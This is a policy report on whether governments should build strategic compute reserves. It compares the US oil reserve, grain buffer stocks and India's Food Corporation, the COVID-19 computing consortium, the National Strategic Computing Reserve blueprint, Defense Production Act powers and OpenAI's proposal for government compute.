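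A more serious mismatch is that the reserve holds only crude, while drivers and factories need fuel. Its planners chose crude in the 1970s because the country had enough refineries and because refined products degrade faster in storage. When Katrina closed refineries along the Gulf coast, petrol ran short, and extra crude could help only refineries elsewhere. This year, wars in Iran and Ukraine have damaged refineries and pushed diesel to record prices (Abnett and Hansen 2026, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*). IEA members hold more than 200 million barrels of diesel in public stocks and agreed in October to give it priority, but the US reserve has none to contribute.

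The government also has no clear idea of how much oil it needs. In October, Occhino (2026) reported in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* a federal watchdog's warning that the reserve was ageing and shrinking and had no target size.

### Oil and compute compared

The oil reserve depends on features of oil that compute mostly lacks.

| Feature | Oil | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Storability | Crude keeps for decades | Unused GPU-hours are lost, and chips become obsolete |
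| Interchangeability | Several grades, which refineries can partly substitute | Depends on the chip, software, memory and network |
| World price | Public benchmarks | Mostly private contracts |
| Clear supply shock | A war or storm can cut supply within days | Installed chips keep working, so most shortages come from demand |
| Speed of release | About two weeks, then months of deliveries | Possibly hours, if users have prepared |

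Storability matters most, because it lets a government build up a large supply slowly and release it quickly. The US reserve was filled gradually over decades, and at its maximum rate it can add about 4% to the world's daily oil supply for three months. To add 4% to the world's compute at the end of 2025, a government would have needed about 800,000 idle H100-equivalents. At $25,000 each, the chips alone would have cost $20 billion, nearly as much as the United States has invested in its whole oil reserve since the 1970s. Nine months later, the same chips would have added only about 2%.

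Compute has the compensating advantage that using it does not deplete it. After a crisis, the government can return borrowed accelerators to their owners in working order and call on them again the next year, whereas a country that has emptied its oil caverns has to find the money and the oil to refill them.

Neither oil nor compute is uniform. A refinery built for heavy, sour crude can't easily switch to light, sweet crude, but traders can swap cargoes so that each refinery gets something suitable. Compute is harder to swap. Ten thousand accelerators scattered across fifty sites could screen drugs well but would struggle to train a large model. A program written for Nvidia's chips may also need weeks of work before it runs well on Google's. A reserve measured only in GPU-hours could therefore hold the wrong kind of compute, just as an oil reserve can hold crude when the shortage is of diesel.

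Because oil has a world price, a government can sell its reserves to the highest bidder and still help everyone who buys fuel, including people in countries that keep no stocks. Compute has no world price. The rent for an H100 chip can vary more than fourfold between suppliers, and a hospital or laboratory might lose an auction to a chatbot company. A compute reserve would therefore have to assign its capacity to chosen users, which makes officials' judgement more important but allows the country that pays to keep the benefit.

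The trigger for releasing reserves is also clearer for oil. Officials can count the tankers that fail to leave a blocked strait, and the world burns each day's oil, so lost production soon becomes a shortage. If TSMC's factories stopped, nearly all installed accelerators would still run the next day, and the shortage would build up over months as expected chips failed to arrive. Most sudden shortages of compute would come from demand, such as a rush of customers to a new model. The resulting price rise would not show that anything had gone wrong, so a compute reserve would need a trigger based on public need, such as an epidemic, or on a visible failure, such as the loss of a large data centre.

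Compute can be released faster than oil. In March, IEA members in Asia and the Pacific could release oil at once, but those in the Americas and Europe needed until the end of the month, according to an IEA (2026) update. A data centre can start a new job in minutes. The delay would come from moving data, checking security, adapting software and stopping existing work, most of which officials and owners can arrange in advance.

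### Lessons for a compute reserve

The oil reserve has steadied prices only modestly. Its record as emergency insurance is more useful for compute, and Hurricane Katrina is the best example. After the storm made landfall on 29 August 2005, the Department of Energy lent oil to refineries whose deliveries had stopped. The first loan arrived on 3 September, but the first oil from the public auction did not move until 26 September. The loans were faster because they went to known users with a specific need, while the auction had to find buyers, compare bids and sign contracts. A compute reserve could work like the loans if it approved its emergency users in advance.

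The department also tests the system with real customers. In 1985 it sold about 1 million barrels to check the pumps and the paperwork, which it had previously tried only in government simulations. It held another test in the autumn of 1990, three months before the Gulf War release, and found that nobody wanted one of the six types of crude on offer. It ran a third test in 2014 because pipelines and oil flows had changed. For compute, the equivalent would be moving a real research job onto borrowed accelerators, and repeating the test whenever the owners change their hardware or software.

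Governments can require private companies to hold reserves without buying the goods themselves, as the IEA's industry stocks show. Those stocks supplied more than a quarter of this year's planned release. Oil companies already keep stocks to run their refineries, so the duty mostly makes them hold more. Cloud companies have no similar stock of GPU-hours, so they would have to meet a reserve duty by agreeing to interrupt some of their work, and the government would need to compensate the customers whose jobs stop.

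A reserve's funding and purpose need protection in years without a crisis. Stored oil earns nothing until it is sold, yet Congress voted to sell 140 million barrels. Accelerators can earn rent every hour, so the pressure to lease out a compute reserve, and then to let the tenants stay, would be stronger. A law could set the capacity that the government must be able to call up, require regular proof that it can do so, and fund replacement chips before the old ones become outdated.

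## What have public grain reserves achieved?

Governments also store grain, which is harder to keep than oil because it spoils and harder to withhold because people need it every day. A compute reserve would have both problems, since accelerators age and people come to rely on the computing time they receive. Many grain reserves have also tried to stabilize prices, which is harder than storing food for emergencies.

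### How a price band works

The manager of a grain buffer stock announces a floor price and a ceiling price. The manager buys all the grain that farmers and traders offer at the floor price, so the market price cannot fall further, and sells to anyone at the ceiling price, which stops the price from rising further. This works only until the manager runs out of money to buy grain or grain to sell. The manager also has to sell old grain before it spoils and buy the same amount of new grain. Wright (2009), in *International grain reserves and other instruments to address volatility in grain markets*, warns that upkeep is especially expensive in humid tropical countries.

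Suppose a country harvests 10 million tonnes of wheat in an average year, and wheat then sells for $200 a tonne. The price falls by $5 for every extra 100,000 tonnes and rises by $5 for every 100,000 tonnes missing. The reserve's manager sets a price floor of $175 and a ceiling of $225, and starts with 1 million tonnes of wheat and $210 million. Storage costs $10 a tonne per year.

A harvest of 9 million tonnes would push the price up to $250, but the manager can hold it at $225 by selling 500,000 tonnes. A harvest of 11 million would push the price down to $150, but the manager can hold it at $175 by buying 500,000. The table shows what happens after three poor or three good harvests in a row.

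| Year | Wheat left after poor harvests | Price | Money left after good harvests | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 tonnes | $225 | $107.5 million | $175 |
| 2 | None | $225 | None | $175 |
| 3 | None | $250 | None | $150 |

In the third poor year the warehouses are empty, and the price is as high as it would be without a reserve. In the third good year the manager has 2 million tonnes of wheat and no money. The price falls to $150, and the manager has to sell wheat to pay for storage, which lowers the price further.

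Good and bad years do not reliably cancel out. If each harvest has an even chance of being 9 million or 11 million tonnes, two consecutive harvests will both be good or both be bad half the time, which is enough to use up the money or the grain. This manager would run out of one of them after about four years on average. Doubling both would roughly quadruple that time, before counting the cost of extra storage, but one would still run out eventually. Wright and Prakash (2011), in *Safeguarding food security in volatile global markets*, argue that every price band with a finite fund eventually fails this way, even if the manager chooses the right prices. They say many have failed in less than a decade. In their numerical model of a band with the same proportions as this one, the price was at the ceiling almost 30% of the time and at the floor about 15%.

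The US Federal Farm Board bought wheat and cotton futures to hold up prices in a falling market. According to Wright, it steadied American wheat prices for about a year, came to own practically all the country's wheat stocks and lost $188 million before Congress disbanded it in 1933. Its buying also left some areas short of wheat while others had too much. Price schemes for tin and Australian wool later collapsed as well. Wright and Prakash say the crash that follows such a collapse is the scheme's largest effect on prices.

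### Crowding out and speculative attack

Private traders also store grain when they expect to profit from it. Williams and Wright, in *Storage and Commodity Markets*, analyse how their decisions interact with public stocks. A trader stores grain if:

expected price next year ≥ (price today + storage cost) × (1 + interest rate)

If wheat costs $200 today, storage costs $10 and interest is 5%, a trader will store wheat only if the expected price next year is at least $220.50. If that price is equally likely to be $250 or $195, the average is $222.50, so storing wheat pays. If the government then promises to sell at $225, the highest price the trader can get falls from $250 to $225, and the average falls to $210. Traders sell their stocks, and the public reserve has to make up for the grain they no longer hold. Economists call it crowding out when government provision reduces private provision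 of the same thing. The price ceiling also weakens farmers' incentive to plant more when they see a shortage coming.

A price floor can encourage traders to store grain, because they know the government will buy it if the price falls. But it also allows a form of speculative attack in which traders buy the whole public stock when the price rises above the floor and sell it back when the price drops.

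An attack can also break the ceiling. Suppose the manager has 500,000 tonnes left, the price is already $225, and everyone expects a harvest of only 8.5 million tonnes. Even if all the reserve's wheat reaches the market next year, the price will be $250. Storage and interest raise the cost of wheat bought today at $225 to $246.75 by then, so traders buy the whole reserve now. Wright and Prakash point out that these traders reduce large swings in price and consumption, because they carry grain into the year when it is scarcest. But the government has sold its wheat too cheaply and has none left to give to people who cannot afford the market price.

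Governments often ban hoarding. Wright and Williams found in *Anti-Hoarding Laws* that a price ceiling can itself cause traders to hold too much grain, and that adding public stocks makes the problem worse.

### Why poor and importing countries keep reserves

Wright opposes price bands but expects countries that import grain to keep reserves, because exporters cannot promise to keep selling in a crisis. In 2007 India banned some exports and closed a futures market even though world supplies were far from an emergency. Attacks in the Black Sea also disrupted exports from Russia and Ukraine this year and drove wheat to record prices, according to S&P Global's *Black Sea disruptions push wheat to record high* (2026).

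Markets also serve people according to what they can pay. When stocks were almost exhausted in 1972–74, a fall of less than 2% in world wheat production more than doubled the annual price. Richer people eat almost as much bread when its price rises, so poorer people have to eat less. Governments fear unrest as well as hunger, and Gouel (2013), in *Food price volatility and domestic stabilization policies in developing countries*, describes intervention as a matter of political survival. In a survey Gouel cites, 35 of 81 developing countries released stocks at subsidised prices in 2007–08.

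The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, a US research and advocacy group, also defends price bands. Its *Buffer Food Stocks for Addressing Volatility and Food Security in Developing Countries* (2024) argues that the manager does not have to forecast prices, because the band follows the market and only slows price changes. Wright and Prakash reply that a band that moves fast enough to avoid losses adds little to what private storage would do anyway. Their reply is weaker where private storage is unreliable. Wright accepts that traders store less when they expect the government to punish hoarders in a crisis, which gives governments a reason to add stocks of their own.

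Reserves work better when governments also control trade. Gouel and Jean (2015), in *Optimal Food Price Stabilization in a Small Open Developing Country*, found that the best combination of storage and trade policy makes domestic prices much steadier. But it moves far more money between farmers and consumers than it adds to the economy, and it can worsen price spikes abroad. Brockhaus points out that under free trade, a country with a reserve also pays to steady prices for a neighbour that has none.

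Wright would base a reserve's size on how much food the most vulnerable people need. Officials would release the grain only when private stocks would otherwise run out, such as in the second year of a severe drought, and would give it directly to people in need. Traders could still profit from ordinary shortages, so they would have less reason to stop storing grain.

### India's Food Corporation

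India runs a far larger system, which supports farmers, holds emergency stocks and feeds people every day. The Food Corporation of India, created by a 1964 law, buys whatever wheat and rice farmers offer at support prices set by the government. A 2013 law entitles up to three quarters of rural people and half of city dwellers to cheap grain. *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Sriram, 2026) reports that about 806 million people are on the rolls. Most get 5 kilograms a month each, and the poorest households get 35 kilograms. The grain has been free since January 2023. The food department's budget this year is 2.35 trillion rupees (roughly $25 billion), or 4.4% of central government spending.

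The corporation must hold a minimum stock each quarter but has no maximum. On 1 April it held 60.4 million tonnes of wheat and rice against a required 21 million, according to Daily Excelsior's *Govt's foodgrain stocks hit 604 lakh tonnes, nearly three times buffer requirement*. At 2024–25 purchase prices, the surplus cost about 1.1 trillion rupees, nearly half the department's yearly budget. By June, rice stocks, including unmilled rice, had reached a record 68.4 million tonnes, according to IntelliNews' *India's rice reserves hit record high as wheat stocks reach five-year peak* (2026).

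Selling surplus grain below cost can lose more money than theft and spillage. India's national auditor valued transit losses from theft, spillage and short loading at 16.5 billion rupees over five years. This summer the government set aside 7.2 million tonnes of rice for ethanol makers at 23.2 rupees a kilogram, according to S&P Global. Rice cost the Food Corporation of India about 37.5 rupees a kilogram in 2024–25, before distribution, so selling all of it would lose about 100 billion rupees, six times the transit losses.

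The research institute ICRIER and the food department disagree about how much grain fails to reach the people entitled to it. ICRIER estimates the share at 28% in 2022–23, down from 47% in 2011–12. The department objects that the newer figure includes grain still in transit or set aside for buffers and other schemes.

The large stocks have been useful in emergencies. During the COVID-19 pandemic the government gave out extra grain. Wheat purchases then fell from 43.3 million tonnes in 2021–22 to 18.8 million a year later. The wheat stock, which might have looked wasteful at 27.3 million tonnes in April 2021, shrank to 7.5 million by April 2024, almost exactly the minimum now required for that date. Ration deliveries of wheat fell by 4.6 million tonnes in 2022–23, but deliveries of rice rose by 7.4 million, so the system delivered more grain overall.

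The effect on market prices is weaker. In February, mills could buy wheat more cheaply from traders than from the government, and Informist Media reported that the corporation sold only about half of what it offered at one auction. By late October, wheat in Delhi had reached a record 3,100 rupees per 100 kilograms despite government sales. Amar Ujala's *गेहूं के दाम ने तोड़ा रिकॉर्ड* (2026) attributes the rise to low private stocks, festival demand and exports to Bangladesh. On 1 November the government held 44.8 million tonnes of wheat, 46% more than a year earlier, according to Makhana Mornings' *India's Wheat Sowing Lags as Public Grain Stocks Rise* (2026). India's Finance Commission warned in 2021 that buying far beyond the required stock creates a shortage in the open market.

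Selling more did help. When the corporation doubled the amount on offer, auction prices fell by 59 to 344 rupees in most states but rose in Maharashtra, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). The declines were about 2% to 11% of the Delhi record. Market prices were still above 3,000 rupees in mid-November.

The effect on hunger is hard to isolate because incomes have also risen. In 2023–24 about 12% of rural households and 10% of urban ones consumed less than 80% of the recommended calories, as did more than a quarter of the poorest tenth of households. Larger rations of wheat and rice would not fully solve the problem, because people also need protein and vitamins. But some people miss out on rations only because the government bases the number of places on the 2011 census. Applying the same coverage rate to today's population would add about 145 million people. The government could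 feed them for years from its surplus, but it would then be obliged to supply them in bad years as well.

The rations have proved hard to cut. The 2013 law set prices at 3 rupees a kilogram for rice and 2 for wheat, and allowed the government to raise them after three years. The government never did, although its economic advisers and the Finance Commission recommended an increase, and it has now promised free grain until 2029. An official committee said in 2015 that covering about 40% of the population would be enough, but the share is still 67%. A trial that replaced grain with cash in part of Jharkhand ended after ten months, and nearly 97% of recipients in a later audit rejected the change.

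These commitments reduce the grain available for the reserve. In 2022–23, rations used 17.1 million of the 18.8 million tonnes of wheat that the corporation bought, leaving only 1.7 million to rebuild the stock.

### Rotation and entitlements in a compute reserve

India's ration programme also keeps its reserve fresh. Its allocation for 2025–26 was 55.4 million tonnes, enough to replace a stock of 60 million in little more than a year. Everyday use could also help sustain a compute reserve, since fees or useful work would help offset the expense of machines that the government has to replace anyway. But old accelerators lose value as faster ones appear, while an old tonne of wheat still feeds as many people as a new one. A government could move its older chips to lighter work, such as running small models for schools, much as India sends surplus rice to distilleries. It should budget for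 a loss on each chip it retires and avoid buying whatever suppliers offer.

A public reserve could crowd out private preparation for compute shortages, even though nobody can store GPU-hours. A company that expects the government to rent out cheap accelerators in every shortage has less reason to sign contracts early or keep spare capacity. Applying Wright's rule for grain would limit the damage, because the government would release compute only in emergencies that the market could not handle, and only to users with a public need, such as laboratories tracking an epidemic.

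Wright also suggests that the government pay biofuel producers and livestock farmers for an option to use their grain to feed people in a severe crisis. Similar options could provide callable capacity for compute, for example by diverting the compute that runs advertising systems.

A public cluster that gives out computing time every day would acquire users with strong reasons to defend it. That could protect its budget, which the US oil reserve has struggled to do, but would make its machines harder to take back in an emergency. The government should therefore state in the terms from the start that it can interrupt access, and keep a fixed number of accelerators to which no user is entitled. India's switch from wheat to rice also suggests a gentler method. If the government needs the newest chips in an emergency, it could move researchers to older ones and give them more hours, so that most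 of their work continues.

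## How could a government call up compute in an emergency?

When COVID-19 reached the United States in early 2020, the government had not agreed with the owners of large computers on which users' work would stop in an epidemic. Agencies, companies and universities improvised an arrangement within weeks, and US officials later based their plan for a standing reserve on it.

### The COVID-19 consortium

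The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium began in March 2020. Its members volunteered time on supercomputers and other very large computing systems, along with staff to help people use them. Scientists applied through a single website, reviewers judged their proposals, and the consortium matched approved projects with suitable machines. It had a working procedure within a week, largely because it borrowed the application system already in use at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US university research.

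The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House blueprint, records that the consortium grew to 43 members from many countries. Their machines had a combined speed of more than 600 petaflops (600 quadrillion calculations per second), roughly half that of Frontier, the Oak Ridge supercomputer. About 18,000 H100 GPUs could match the consortium's speed at the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations use.

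Reviewers considered more than 180 proposals, and over 100 projects ran. Researchers studied the structure of the virus, searched for drugs, simulated how air carries infection and modelled demand for hospital beds. These numbers don't show whether any treatment reached patients sooner. The blueprint calls the consortium a success, but several of its writers worked for the agencies that had supplied the machines.

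Pandemic work put some research projects on hold by taking machines and staff that normally served other scientists. The blueprint acknowledges that such diversions could harm American competitiveness in the long run, but it does not estimate how much work was lost.

The consortium's other problems had little to do with the supply of machines. It had no formal agreements with its members, so it accepted only research that scientists could publish openly, which excluded companies that wanted to keep a possible drug secret until they had a patent. Researchers also struggled to get data, and according to the blueprint, earlier contact with the health and disaster agencies would have led to more projects involving patients. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) adds that the consortium had no plan for closing. It shrank as applications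 dwindled, which suited a volunteer effort but would not suit a cloud company waiting to get 10,000 accelerators back.

### The 2021 blueprint

The National Strategic Computing Reserve would make most of these arrangements before a crisis. Its providers would include federal laboratories, universities, nonprofit organisations and cloud companies, which would contribute software, data and experts as well as machines. Researchers working on the emergency would submit proposals explaining how ready their team was, what the work might achieve and which resources it needed. They would also promise to publish their results, data and code.

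A programme office would run the reserve, and a separate federal body would oversee it. If a hurricane wrecked a chemical plant and officials needed to know where the fumes would drift, the office would compare the event with activation criteria it had written in advance and ask the oversight body to approve a call-up. Providers would then release machines, and a matching team would assign them to modellers. If the event fitted none of the criteria, the office could still request activation. After the emergency, the office would return the machines to normal use and record what went wrong. It would hold at least one exercise a year so that the staff who run the computers would already know the epidemiologists and hurricane modellers who would use the machines in an emergency.

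The blueprint leaves the office to write the criteria for calling up compute, although vague triggers are a weakness in any callable capacity. It drew on only seven responses to a public consultation, and no large cloud company replied in its own name. In its reply, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, suggested that owners should decide what to pledge but should have no right to withdraw a pledged machine once an emergency required it.

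Federally funded providers would receive money for extra machines, which they would use for their own work in normal times. In return, they would hand over a much larger share of the whole system in an emergency than the reserve paid for. Suppose a laboratory plans to buy 10,000 accelerators, and the reserve pays for 2,000 more in exchange for half of the total. The laboratory's researchers would have 12,000 accelerators in normal times, 2,000 more than planned, and 6,000 in an emergency, 4,000 fewer than planned. They would get more computing time overall as long as emergencies took up less than a third of the time. This gives laboratories a reason to volunteer, although extra time in normal periods does not save a project that loses its machine in an emergency.

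The programme office would cost an estimated $2 million a year, and a software platform that lets users run their work on any provider's machines would cost another $2 million a year. For extra capacity, the blueprint recommends adding 20% to what an agency invests in computing. An agency that invests $500 million a year would spend another $100 million, 25 times the cost of the office and platform combined. The 20% comes from agencies' experience with similar schemes, and the blueprint does not estimate how much computing any particular disaster would require.

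### Paying airlines for a promise

The blueprint takes its models from transport. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet consists of aircraft that US airlines fly commercially but have promised to the military for use in a crisis. The United States Merchant Marine, the country's commercial ships and their civilian crews, carries military cargo in wartime.

The government compensates airlines for joining the air fleet mainly by letting them compete for the military's peacetime passenger and cargo contracts. Airlines that pledge more aircraft can earn a larger share. In return, they must keep at least four crews for each pledged aircraft. If the military activates the fleet, the airlines fly the missions with their own crews, and the government pays for the flights at rates set in advance.

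The US Civil Reserve Air Fleet has three stages, from regional crisis to national mobilisation, so commanders can call up a few aircraft without taking them all. They have used it for the Gulf War in 1990–91, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021, when six airlines supplied 18 aircraft to carry people onward after military planes had flown them out of Kabul.

Under the Maritime Security Program, the government instead pays shipowners a yearly stipend of several million dollars for each of about 60 commercial ships they agree to make available.

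For compute, the government could reserve part of its normal cloud spending for companies that pledge accelerators. Suppose it sets aside $3 billion a year, and one company pledges 20,000 accelerators while another pledges 10,000. The first could earn $2 billion of business and the second $1 billion. Lending 20,000 accelerators for a month would cost the first company about $39 million in lost rent at October's price of $2.74 an hour, a small amount compared with its $2 billion of business. The government would then be paying for callable capacity with business that agencies were going to give someone anyway, although agencies might pay higher prices because fewer companies could bid.

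Cloud companies have less reason than airlines to accept such a deal. Military customers help an airline fill empty seats, but a cloud company that has already leased every accelerator does not need them. Wars also tend to reduce demand for air travel, which frees aircraft for the military. An emergency can instead increase demand for cloud services, as the pandemic did in the spring of 2020 when people began to work from home. A cloud company might therefore have to break promises to its best customers when they most needed its services, and it would want compensation for that as well as for lost rent.

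### A gas leak and a volcano

On 21 August 2024, 20 experts met in Washington to discuss how the reserve would work. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre that advises the White House, ran the meeting as a tabletop exercise, in which the experts talked through an imagined emergency without moving any data or starting any computers. Most participants came from federal agencies and national laboratories, with a few from universities and none from companies.

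The first scenario was a liquefied natural gas spill of unprecedented scale in the Chesapeake Bay, so its environmental effects would be hard to predict. The second was a large eruption of Mount Rainier in Washington State, which participants considered one week and then six months after the event. They listed the resources their agencies could offer, the people who might use them, the standards for choosing between requests and the laws that would let them act.

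Cohen and Patel draw three findings from the discussion. The first is that nobody has settled what the reserve is for. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the federal response to disasters, had more than a dozen emergencies in effect at the time. Participants thought the reserve should respond to more than pandemics, but not to all of these emergencies. They disagreed about whether it should help with operations, such as planning evacuation routes, or only with research, such as predicting how volcanic ash will affect the climate. Planning an evacuation requires tested software and access to a machine within minutes or hours, while climate researchers can wait for their proposal to be reviewed. The official newsletter, NITRD (2025), made the finding sound more settled by reporting that the reserve "can work across crises of different scales and functions".

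The second finding is that, between emergencies, the reserve could keep lists of machines, datasets and contacts, arrange agreements between agencies, and explain to disaster managers what supercomputers can do for them. Several participants said their next step would be to find out what their agencies had and were allowed to share. Only six of the 20 had returned a questionnaire on those subjects before the meeting.

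The third finding is that agencies lack the legal authority to help. Participants thought they could solve technical problems fairly quickly, but getting permission to share machines or data could take months and might require action by Congress or the president.

| Agency | Obstacle in an emergency |
|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | Needs emergency authority before outsiders can see restricted health data |
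| NASA | Needs emergency authority to give computing to people who are not already in its systems |
| Defense Department | Allows only its own users with security clearances on its supercomputers |
| National Science Foundation | Needs no authority to release machines, because it owns none |

Under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster law, FEMA can already assign other agencies' resources to a response once the president has declared an emergency. But a FEMA request does not give a university researcher a security clearance or determine who may read hospital records. Agencies would have to agree on those rules in advance, and participants disagreed about whether each pair of agencies should sign its own agreement or each agency should sign one with the reserve. Six agencies would need up to 15 agreements under the first method and six under the second.

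The exercise showed that public machines are hard to borrow, even when one part of the government is borrowing from another. It could not show whether the companies that own most of the world's compute would interrupt their customers, because the organisers invited no companies.

### The pilot office since the exercise

The reserve has a pilot office within the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research. The office's members are the Defense Department, the Army, the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and the NSF. FEMA took part in the exercise but is not a member, although it would coordinate the response to most of the disasters the reserve is meant for.

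NITRD lists the exercise and a March 2025 workshop as the office's two activities. Unlike the exercise, the workshop included people from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The *DECIDE Workshop Report* (2025) focuses on research into decisions under uncertainty, and says the government still needs to create the reserve. It recommends exercises about twice a year, standing teams with funding for several years, and a new body to coordinate the work. The exercises would show, for example, whether a model could deliver an answer in ten minutes or would need three months.

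Five years after the blueprint, the reserve is still a plan. Neither the office's list of activities nor the workshop's findings mention a signed provider, an activation rule or a test on real machines. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), which covers a request for $7.8 billion of federal computing research, does not include the reserve in its long list of abbreviations. This omission is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the other sources.

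Money probably isn't the main obstacle, since the office and platform would cost only $4 million a year. In May, the White House approved $9 billion to relieve the intelligence agencies' shortage of AI chips, according to a news report that OpenAI has cited. Those agencies know what they want the chips for, whereas no agency has the emergency reserve as its main responsibility.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

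If an emergency came before compute owners had signed any agreements, the president could use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which grants broad powers over private industry for national defence. Dodge (2024) explains in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, a paper from Vanderbilt University's policy centre, how two parts of the law could supply GPUs. Dodge wants the government to build a permanent public cloud, but the same powers would apply in an emergency.

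Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of everyone else's. If Nvidia had already sold all the chips it would ship this quarter, a priority order would move the government to the front of the queue. As Dodge reads the law, the president must first find that the chips are scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise get them without seriously disrupting the civilian market. In 2022 the Biden administration used this power to relieve a shortage of baby formula, so the definition of national defence has not been a tight constraint.

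Title III lets the president buy goods directly, or promise to buy them, to build up industry that defence needs. The president must find that the goods are essential, that industry would not otherwise supply enough, and that buying is the most practical and cost-effective solution. Congress must approve purchases above $50 million. The president can waive these conditions in a national emergency or to prevent a severe shortfall in defence capability, and Dodge notes that presidents often do.

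Funding would constrain the government before legal authority did. The fund that pays for Title III purchases can hold no more than $750 million, not counting the current year's appropriation. At $50,000 for each H100 with its share of the server, network and building, the $50 million limit would allow 1,000 accelerators and the full $750 million would buy 15,000. The larger purchase would be about 1% of Colossus 2, and would use money that the government also needs for other defence supplies. Dodge recommends that Congress raise both limits or exempt GPUs from the $50 million limit.

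Ordering chips would also be too slow for most emergencies, because a priority order does not shorten the wait for a data centre to house them. Existing cloud capacity would be more useful. Title I covers services as well as goods, so a president could probably order a cloud company to run an epidemic model before its other customers' work. The law also protects a company from claims by customers whose orders it delays to comply. That protection would not help a hospital whose software stopped, and officials would have to decide quickly which customers to spare. Dodge cites a similar warning from the government's auditors that priority orders for chips could leave a maker of lifesaving medical equipment without supplies.

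The law's flexibility worries critics. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have used a growing definition of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. Dodge's case for GPUs shows how broadly the definition can be read. It rests partly on cloud computing's status as critical infrastructure, which Congress added to the definition of national defence in 2003. It also rests on the Act's support for renewable energy, because AI might help choose sites for wind farms.

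The US government has already used the Act for purposes other than chips, including with AI companies. In January 2024 the Biden administration used it to make developers report safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). In February 2026 it came up in a Pentagon ultimatum to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). In June, President Trump invoked it to rebuild weapon stocks after the Iran war (The National, 2026, *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*). Companies that have seen the Act used this way might sign a voluntary agreement to get clearer terms, but they might also hesitate to tell officials how much capacity they have.

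Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so a reserve that depended on them could lose its legal basis on a fixed date. An order would also not solve the problems that slowed the COVID-19 consortium, because researchers would still need data, software that runs on the company's machines and someone to show them how to use it.

### When the crisis disables the reserve

Hewlett Packard Enterprise also warned in its reply that an emergency might disrupt the machines in the reserve. In the Mount Rainier scenario, ash could block air filters and cause faults on power lines, reducing computing capacity just as modellers needed it to predict where the ash would go next. When Mount St Helens erupted in 1980, ash fell across central and eastern Washington, where companies now run large data centres.

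Spreading the reserve across regions would protect it from local disasters. If the government needs N accelerators and wants to survive the loss of any one of k regions, then:

accelerators in each region = N ÷ (k − 1)

An epidemic response that needs a million GPU-hours in a week requires about 6,000 accelerators. If the reserve must still provide them after losing one region, two regions must hold 6,000 each, for a total of 12,000. With three regions the total falls to 9,000, and with five to 7,500. The extra machines would cost little if they did ordinary work the rest of the time, but users would need copies of their data and software in every region, because moving a large dataset takes hours or days and the network might be down.

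Spreading sites across regions does not protect them from a weakness they all share. A cyberattack on software that most providers use could stop machines in all five regions at once, and the companies would want their engineers and spare capacity to restore their own customers' services. A long power cut across several states would leave data centres running on generators and competing with hospitals for fuel. To guard against such events, the government could keep a small part of the reserve on different software and a separate power supply, though this part would cost more to run.

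Participants in the 2024 exercise listed mobile power, alternative communications and data centres in shipping containers among the resources that could help after an eruption. A container of accelerators could run a local flood or ash model for a few days without any outside connection. It could not replace a supercomputer, and someone would have to keep its software and maps up to date.

The blueprint's common platform adds a weakness. If every request had to pass through it, its failure would lock users out of machines that still worked. Providers could reduce the risk by keeping emergency accounts, copies of essential software and a list of telephone numbers, all usable without the platform, and by switching the platform off during one of the yearly exercises.

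## Should governments own compute for defence and intelligence?

An emergency reserve of borrowed machines would be of little use to a spy agency. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) do their secret work on networks that never connect to the public internet, so they could not send it to a university's supercomputer or an ordinary commercial data centre, however quickly the owner freed the machines. They need secure capacity in place beforehand, and OpenAI has made the best-known case for the government to acquire it.

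### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2025 Sam Altman wrote on X that it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure, as long as they also received the gains. He called for a "strategic national reserve of computing power", according to The Standard, and pointed out that large projects take years to finish. OpenAI and its competitors were already delaying new features because they lacked compute. Altman was also open to low-interest government loans for such projects if the public received the payoff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025).

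Six months later Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the party leaders in both houses of Congress to ask for "strategic compute", a ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical operators large enough to run the most advanced AI systems. Lehane compared it to the oil reserve and wrote that national security work needs compute that is "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control". Altman had spoken of ownership, but a leased data centre could meet Lehane's description. Lehane did not repeat Altman's condition that the government should share in the gains, and left the method and the budget to Congress and the administration.

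The argument rests on leading models improving within months while a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Nvidia also typically releases a faster chip every year, so if Congress voted the money in January 2027 and an agency ordered everything at once, the site would open in early 2029 with chips about two generations old. The agency could get newer chips by securing the building and power first and choosing the chips last, but it would still have to start long before it knew which models it would want to run.

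Secrecy makes agencies wait longer for compute. Data centres for classified work are physically separate and follow stricter rules, and companies cannot quickly convert commercial sites, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Agencies can move some problems to their unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warn that this could expose secrets. For example, a list of search terms can reveal whom an agency is watching.

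Lehane's example of good planning is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, which owns the laboratory, bought the machine before OpenAI's o3 model existed. The laboratory unveiled the machine in 2024, and when o3 came out the next year, researchers could run it on Venado for national security work without waiting for new hardware.

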